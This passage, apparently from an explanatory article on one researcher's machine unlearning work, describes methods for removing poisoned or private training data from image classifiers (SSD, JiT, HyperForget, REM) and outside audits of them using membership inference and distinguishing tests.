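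The target is a fifth rather than zero because some of the patched pictures really do belong to the attacker's chosen class, about one in ten if there are ten classes. The network would get those wrong only if it were damaged, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers set the target below 10 per cent.

They also changed the importance measure, replacing the squared length in loss-free SSD with the length itself. Squaring makes the importances more extreme. If a parameter's estimated importance for the full training data is wrongly close to zero, its ratio becomes very large, and SSD shrinks a parameter that the network needs.

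The table gives averages over two datasets, three amounts of poison and ten discovery rates, from 10 to 100 per cent. A network is "healed" to the extent that it correctly classifies test images that contain the patch.

| | Poison healed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 18.24 | 0.00 |
| Retraining without the discovered poison | 40.68 | +0.04 |
| SSD with the benchmark's own search | 83.41 | −5.68 |
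| SSD with the new search | 87.52 | −3.76 |
| New search and new importance measure | 93.72 | −1.41 |

The full method could work from one discovered picture, healing 68 per cent on average, whereas SSD achieved nothing. It worked less well when the trigger was harder to separate from the picture. With a faint wave pattern across the whole image, it healed 81 per cent on a Vision Transformer, but only 24 per cent if the owner had found just one example. With a patch that moved from corner to corner, one example was no use. Schoepf and colleagues excluded attacks that only change labels, since those pictures have no common pattern to remove.

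### Just in Time unlearning

All these versions of SSD need the training data at least once. An owner who has deleted the data, or had only temporary access to it, cannot compute the importances. Chundawat and colleagues had used the term zero-shot unlearning for this harder problem, in which the owner has only the trained network and the forget set. The two methods they proposed for it could remove only whole classes.

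Foster's answer was Just in Time unlearning (JiT), which he developed with Schoepf, Brintrup and two researchers from Cambridge's computer science department, Kyle Fogarty and Cengiz Öztireli. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning at Scale via Lipschitz Regularization* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) presented the method in February 2024. JiT can also unlearn subclasses and single images.

JiT takes a picture $x$ from the forget set and makes $N$ copies, each with different random noise $\xi_j$ added to the pixels. It then computes

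$$\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert f(x)-f(x+\xi_j)\rVert}{\lVert\xi_j\rVert}$$

which is the change in the network's output divided by the size of the noise, averaged over the copies. A training step then adjusts the parameters to make $\ell$ smaller. JiT treats the outputs for the noisy copies as fixed targets, so the step pulls the output for the original picture towards them. It goes through the forget set only once.

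Suppose the hospital's network gives one of the patient's photographs a probability of 0.95 for "harmless" and 0.05 for "suspicious". A copy with noise of size 2 gets 0.65 and 0.35, and a copy with noise of size 4 gets 0.55 and 0.45. The copies' outputs differ from the original's by 0.424 and 0.566. Dividing each difference by the size of the noise gives 0.212 and 0.141, and $\ell$ is their average, 0.177. If training moves the original's output to 0.75 and 0.25 and the copies' outputs stay the same, $\ell$ falls to 0.071. The network is now less sure about this photograph, and its output changes less when noise is added.

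#### From information gain to curvature

In the first version of the paper, Foster and his co-authors justified this using Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant $k$ times the change in its input. Here, $\ell$ estimates how large $k$ would have to be near one picture. Earlier work had associated poor generalisation with high sensitivity to small input changes. They reasoned that flattening the function around a picture would remove what the network had memorised about it and leave general knowledge intact.

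The paper gained a co-author, Zack Dugue, a new title and a new argument before it appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) starts from information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. If a network could have predicted a photograph's label from the other photographs, training on it adds almost no information and there is little to forget. Otherwise, training has to bend the network's function to fit that one point. Strong curvature around an example is therefore a sign that the network learned something from it, and smoothing the function there should remove that information. In a classifier, this smoothing moves the boundary between classes.

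Most of this argument is heuristic. Information gain has an exact definition, but the step from information to curvature is only plausible, since a classifier's output also bends at ordinary class boundaries shaped by thousands of examples. The loss measures slope rather than curvature, so JiT would flatten even a straight ramp, which has no curvature. A network's output can also be flat around a picture it has learned. If the network confidently recognises the picture and all its noisy copies, $\ell$ is already close to zero and JiT has almost nothing to correct.

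The method also came before its justification in terms of information gain, although the published abstract presents JiT as derived from it. The pseudocode is the same in both versions. The evidence for the link consists of experiments on simple low-dimensional problems and a test in which a small network's uncertainty about a forgotten class came to resemble a retrained model's. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical connection needs to be stronger and that they cannot yet offer guarantees.

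#### Faces and SSD's settings

In the revised manuscript before the journal version, they repeated the face recognition test on VGG11, an older image network design than ResNet18. The table gives the results for removing one of the 105 celebrities. Boundary Shrinking is a zero-shot method by another group.

| | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 93.9 | 13.8 |
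| Retrained model | 100.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| JiT | 91.4 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Boundary Shrinking | 93.6 | 79.4 | 42.4 |
| SSD | 55.8 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Bad Teacher | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

JiT did well here with less data than SSD or Bad Teacher, and with settings carried over from CIFAR-100. SSD did surprisingly badly, given its success with faces on ResNet18. For the same five celebrities on VGG11, its retain accuracy was 55.8, 73.7, 0.8, 86.0 and 47.4 per cent, with the network left unusable in the third case.

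The most likely cause is the benchmark's use of one pair of settings for all five people. Those values were evidently too aggressive for this network, by an amount that varied greatly from person to person. Testing SSD on the fourth celebrity alone would not have revealed the failure on the third. The comparison left out adaptive SSD, so it does not show whether a better choice of $\alpha$ for each person would have prevented the failures.

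#### Results on larger networks

JiT also had trouble removing classes from the Vision Transformer. After it was used to remove the rocket class, the network still recognised 52 per cent of rockets, compared with zero after Boundary Shrinking. For lamps, accuracy fell only from 97 to 94 per cent. Foster and his co-authors note that large pretrained networks can be robust to noise. This would explain the lamp result, because the network would still classify the noisy copies as lamps and the loss would change it little.

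The same network forgot too much when tested on subclasses with different settings. Its accuracy fell to zero on all five subclasses tested, including babies and the sea, on which retrained models still scored 93 and 95 per cent. In those two cases, accuracy on the retained data fell from about 96 per cent to 87.

The largest test used a Vision Transformer with about 300 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. JiT reduced accuracy on the forget set from 100 to 10 per cent, and retain accuracy from 86.0 to 83.6 per cent. Boundary Shrinking kept retain accuracy at 85.9 per cent but left forget accuracy at 60 per cent. Without a retrained model for comparison, it is unclear whether 10 per cent is the right level. JiT has a clearer advantage in speed, running more than five times faster than Boundary Shrinking on the smaller transformer. The February abstract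 describes JiT's performance as state of the art for zero-shot unlearning, while the published abstract describes JiT as "competitive".

Like SSD, JiT depends heavily on its settings, the learning rate and the amount of noise. The learning rate for removing a class was 0.0003 on VGG11 and 1.5 on the Vision Transformer, 5,000 times as high. Removing random pictures from the transformer required a lower rate of 0.01. Surprisingly, more noise made VGG11 forget less, because the loss divides by the size of the noise.

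Foster and his co-authors found these values with 250 trial runs for each type of request, then applied them to other classes. This is a practical problem for the zero-shot setting, because judging a trial requires measuring accuracy on data that should not be forgotten, and an owner with only the network and the forget set has no such data. Limiting the size of each update made JiT more stable but less effective.

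The paper restricts its claims to classifiers and advises caution with networks that use batch normalisation, a common technique that makes the output for one picture depend on the others processed with it. It also warns that JiT comes with no certification, so organisations that use it badly might believe they have removed a person's data when they have not.

### HyperForget

Foster's other unlearning paper of 2024 was *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks* (Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration with researchers outside Brintrup's lab, including David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Mila, an AI institute in the same city. José Miguel Lara Rangel of Cambridge was the lead author and Foster the third. The paper was presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

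Their idea, HyperForget, uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of another network, instead of editing a trained network. The researchers trained many small classifiers on handwritten digits and saved 3.7 million snapshots of their parameters, each with a record of the error on every digit. They then trained a diffusion model, the kind of system that turns random noise into pictures, to turn noise into parameters that would produce requested errors. To forget the digit 2, a user requests a high error on 2 and low errors on the other digits. A single generator can serve many requests, whereas retraining has to start again for each one.

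The better of two designs produced networks that recognised no 2s and got 90.7 per cent of the other digits right, against 91.9 per cent for a retrained model. Networks from the other design got 73.7 per cent right. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers generated several networks for each request and kept the best.

This was only a proof of concept. The classifiers had seven hidden units, and the generator could forget only whole digits from 0 to 4, because the researchers had fixed 5 to 9 as digits to keep. Lara Rangel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach would work at a larger scale. They also rule it out for strict privacy requests, because the generator still holds everything that the networks it produces have forgotten.

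## After Cambridge: his later work and new tests of his methods, from 2025

Foster's studentship ended in January 2025, and there is little public record of his career after that. The alumni page of the AgriFoRwArdS CDT lists current jobs for many of his contemporaries but not for him, and says he was still working to submit his thesis. The page mentions events of September 2025, so it was updated then or later, but his entry may be older.

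No newer source confirms that he submitted his thesis, passed the oral examination or took a job, and the thesis's final title is unknown. He is still listed as a doctoral student on the Institute for Manufacturing's *People*, an undated list of lab members. This can be consistent with his listing on a page of alumni, because a studentship is a funded place, and a student whose funding has ended normally remains a doctoral candidate until the examination. The evidence doesn't support calling him Dr Foster or naming an employer.

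The latest paper listed under *Foster, Jack* in ML Anthology is the 2025 journal version of the JiT paper. Its first version dates from February 2024, so no research that is certainly his is known to have begun after he left the programme. Since then, other people, including his closest collaborator, have done most of the work on his methods.

### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Schoepf co-wrote all four of Foster's papers in that index. ML Anthology's *Schoepf, Stefan* lists two more without Foster. One is a 2024 workshop paper on red teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. The other, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), came out of an internship at Google DeepMind and returned to the problem of corrupted training data. Brintrup is a co-author, and the other five co-authors are from Google DeepMind and Google Research.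 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

The paper helps in judging SSD because it offers an account of when methods of that family fail. It rates each task by its discovery rate, which is the share of corrupted examples that the owner has found, and its regularity, which is how much the corrupted examples have in common. Pictures with a poison trigger are highly regular because they share both the trigger patch and the false label. Randomly mislabelled pictures share nothing, and pictures from two classes with swapped labels fall in between.

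Schoepf and his new co-authors tested Potion instead of SSD because it builds on SSD and removes poison better. Potion did well on poison but failed badly on less regular corruption. They think this is because it relies on the unwanted data occupying a small, concentrated part of the network. A trigger may well be stored that way, but there is no reason to expect a network to store unrelated mistakes in the same place.

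SSD's privacy argument rests on much the same assumption. Schoepf and colleagues count removing a whole class as a regular task and removing random pictures as an irregular one. If they are right, SSD should be good at removing whole classes but poor at removing random pictures.

REM handles irregular corruption by directing it into new neurons, which it adds to the trained network with random parameters. It first trains the original neurons away from the corrupted examples that the owner has found, stopping when accuracy on them falls below a threshold, a rule adapted from Potion. This damages the network, so REM repairs it using all the training data, including any corruption not yet found. During the repair, every example passes through all the original neurons but only some of the new ones. The discovered examples all share one set of new neurons, which learns the corruption, while further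 training keeps the original neurons from relearning those examples. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons.

The table gives averages for a small image network, ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted pictures. The averages cover the three kinds of corruption and discovery rates from 10 to 100 per cent. "Healed" is accuracy on the corrupted pictures, judged by their true labels. The combined score is the product of the two accuracies in each run, averaged across runs.

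| | Healed (%) | Accuracy on clean test pictures (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16 | 90.54 | 73.40 |
| Retraining without the discovered examples | 53.61 | 90.46 | 48.52 |
| Bad Teacher | 46.17 | 90.23 | 41.60 |
| Potion | 49.39 | 53.06 | 36.16 |
| No unlearning | 35.33 | 89.94 | 31.72 |

Potion succeeded on poison, which its average obscures, but it was destructive on other tasks, as the drop in clean accuracy from 90 to 53 per cent shows. REM used the same settings for every task, but its repair step needs the full training data. It therefore cannot help an owner who has deleted the data, which is the situation SSD was designed for.

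SSD's best result in tests by outside researchers is still on the 2024 poison benchmark by Goel and colleagues, which *Potion* later used. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of two classes, no method, including SSD, did well if the model's owner had found only some of the mislabeled examples.

### A membership test that allows for easy pictures

The original SSD experiments measured forgetting with a simple membership inference attack, and critics object that such attacks can miss what a network still remembers. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, by Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt of ETH Zurich, ran SSD against both a simple attack and a stronger one, which uses four reference networks trained only on the retain set. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, the stronger attack's score is in essence

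$$s(x)=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{r=1}^{4}p_r(y\mid x)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the tested network gives to the right label and $p_r$ is the probability from reference network $r$. Suppose the hospital's network gives 0.99 to the right label for a very ordinary mole and 0.80 for a strange one. A simple attack would pick the ordinary mole as the likelier training example. If the reference networks average 0.98 on the ordinary mole and 0.20 on the strange one, the scores are 0.01 and 1.39. The strange mole is now the obvious suspect, because only a network that had trained on it would be so sure.

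The ETH researchers removed random pictures from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and from Swin-T, a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The figures below are the percentage chance that an attack ranks a forget-set picture above an unseen one, averaged over three runs. Retrained models scored about 50 in every case.

| Network and share forgotten | Simple attack, original | Simple attack, SSD | Reference attack, original | Reference attack, SSD |
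|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 1% | 59.99 | 59.69 | 60.11 | 59.69 |
| ResNet18, 10% | 59.51 | 59.51 | 59.50 | 59.50 |
| ResNet18, 50% | 59.39 | 59.39 | 56.42 | 56.42 |
| Swin-T, 1% | 94.68 | 67.13 | 87.77 | 68.08 |
| Swin-T, 10% | 94.70 | 86.89 | 86.40 | 84.36 |
| Swin-T, 50% | 94.70 | 74.77 | 79.74 | 74.84 |

On ResNet18, SSD had almost no effect. For the two larger forget sets, its scores matched the original model's to two decimal places, and the model still recognised every picture it was meant to forget. SSD's selection rule may not have selected any parameters for sets that large. But SSD also barely improved on the original model for the 1 per cent set, which is well within the usual size range. This is probably because a random sample resembles the rest of the training data, so few parameters matter much more to the sample than to the rest.

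SSD did change the Swin-T network, but removing 1 per cent of the pictures cut test accuracy from 61.24 to 41.99 per cent. The size of the drop varied widely between runs.

The transformer results also support the criticism of simple attacks. When half the pictures were to be forgotten, SSD was about 45 per cent of the way from the original model to the retrained one as measured by the simple attack, but 17 per cent as measured by the reference attack. For a tenth of the pictures, the figures were 18 and 6 per cent. Further training on the retain set, also with a tenth to be forgotten, scored 56.86 on the simple attack, fairly close to chance, but 62.40 on the reference attack.

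The simple attack worked better than the reference attack against the transformer before unlearning. The reference attack was stronger after unlearning, when a method had lowered the network's confidence without making the forgotten pictures look new.

It also detected the opposite error. Bad Teacher scored 24.98 on Swin-T when 1 per cent of the data was forgotten, so far below chance that an attacker could reverse the guesses to pick out the forgotten pictures. SSD removed too little in these tests, but it did not make the forgotten pictures stand out in this way.

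SSD's failure on ResNet18 stands, because the simple attack also found it without any reference networks. The reference attack is a worst-case test, and the best defence of SSD is that few real attackers could carry it out. They would need four networks trained on the retained data, and an owner able to train those would have no use for fast unlearning. Random forget sets are also SSD's hardest task, and the comparison did not include adaptive SSD, which always selects some parameters.

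JiT has had less scrutiny. The ETH paper mentions its local smoothing as a related idea but does not test it.

### Telling an unlearned network from a retrained one

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) sets out a direct test of whether an unlearned network looks like a retrained one, using a game borrowed from cryptography. An adversary receives the original network, the training data, the forget set and a description of the unlearning method. A challenger then gives the adversary two networks in random order, one unlearned and one retrained, and the adversary must say which is which. Unlearning succeeds if the adversary can do no better than chance.

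They played the game with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using SSD, Bad Teacher, amnesiac unlearning and a method with a formal guarantee. The adversary had two tools. One was the membership attack from the SSD paper's code, and the other measured how far a network's outputs on slightly noisy copies of the forget set had moved from the original network's outputs. Unlearned networks tended to stay much closer to the original than retrained ones.

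In 128 trials with random forget sets, the adversary was right more than 60 per cent of the time at every set size, and more often as the sets grew. It was always right when the forget set was a whole class, even though SSD had looked best on whole classes when the test was accuracy.

Most of the fast methods pushed the membership score below the retrained model's, which made them distinguishable from retraining. SSD was the exception once the forget set exceeded 30 pictures. This may be partly because Brimhall and colleagues set the threshold $\alpha$ to 100. The SSD paper used values no higher than 50, and a higher threshold leaves more of the network unchanged.

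However, SSD would lose this game with any settings because it involves no random step. The adversary can run SSD on the original network and see which of the two candidates matches the result. Brimhall and colleagues prove that no method without randomness can win when ordinary training is random, as it is for neural networks.

The proof is sound as an argument about indistinguishability, but it establishes little about privacy. The adversary in the game already holds the forget set and learns only that someone has run SSD. A patient would care more about whether a stranger could recover something about her photographs. Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that their adversary is very strong, and argue that a method that passed would also be safe against weaker ones. But failing the game does not show that a weaker adversary would succeed.

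Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, object to absolute comparisons of this kind for another reason. Two networks trained from scratch without the forget set can still differ, for instance because of different batch sizes. A sensitive enough test would then fail a network that had never trained on the data. They propose testing instead whether the unlearned network's outputs are closer to those of a retrained network or to those of the original.

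This requires a measure of distance between two sets of outputs. One that they single out for privacy and unlearning is the hockey-stick divergence,

$$\mathrm{HS}_\gamma(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_{0\le g\le 1}\left(\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g]\right)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of outputs, $g$ is a function that picks out the outputs on which they differ most, and $\gamma$ sets how much difference to tolerate. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, an output that occurs 12 per cent of the time under $P$ and 10 per cent under $Q$ adds nothing, because 0.12 is less than 1.5 × 0.10. If it occurs 30 per cent of the time under $P$ instead, it adds 0.15.

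Ribero (2026) reports in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* that this relative test correctly passed the networks retrained from scratch, which the ordinary test had flagged as unsafe. Among the approximate methods, only training on random labels passed. SSD, pruning and further training all failed, meaning their outputs remained closer to those of the original network. SSD's failure fits the ETH results, in which SSD often left the network almost unchanged.

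The test is easy to pass because a network need only be nearer to the retrained model than to the original. Random labels can pass it and still leave a trace of their own, as Golatkar and colleagues had found years earlier. Ribero also used simplified versions of all the methods, because the aim was to try out the test, and cautioned that ranking them for practical use would take more rigorous experiments.
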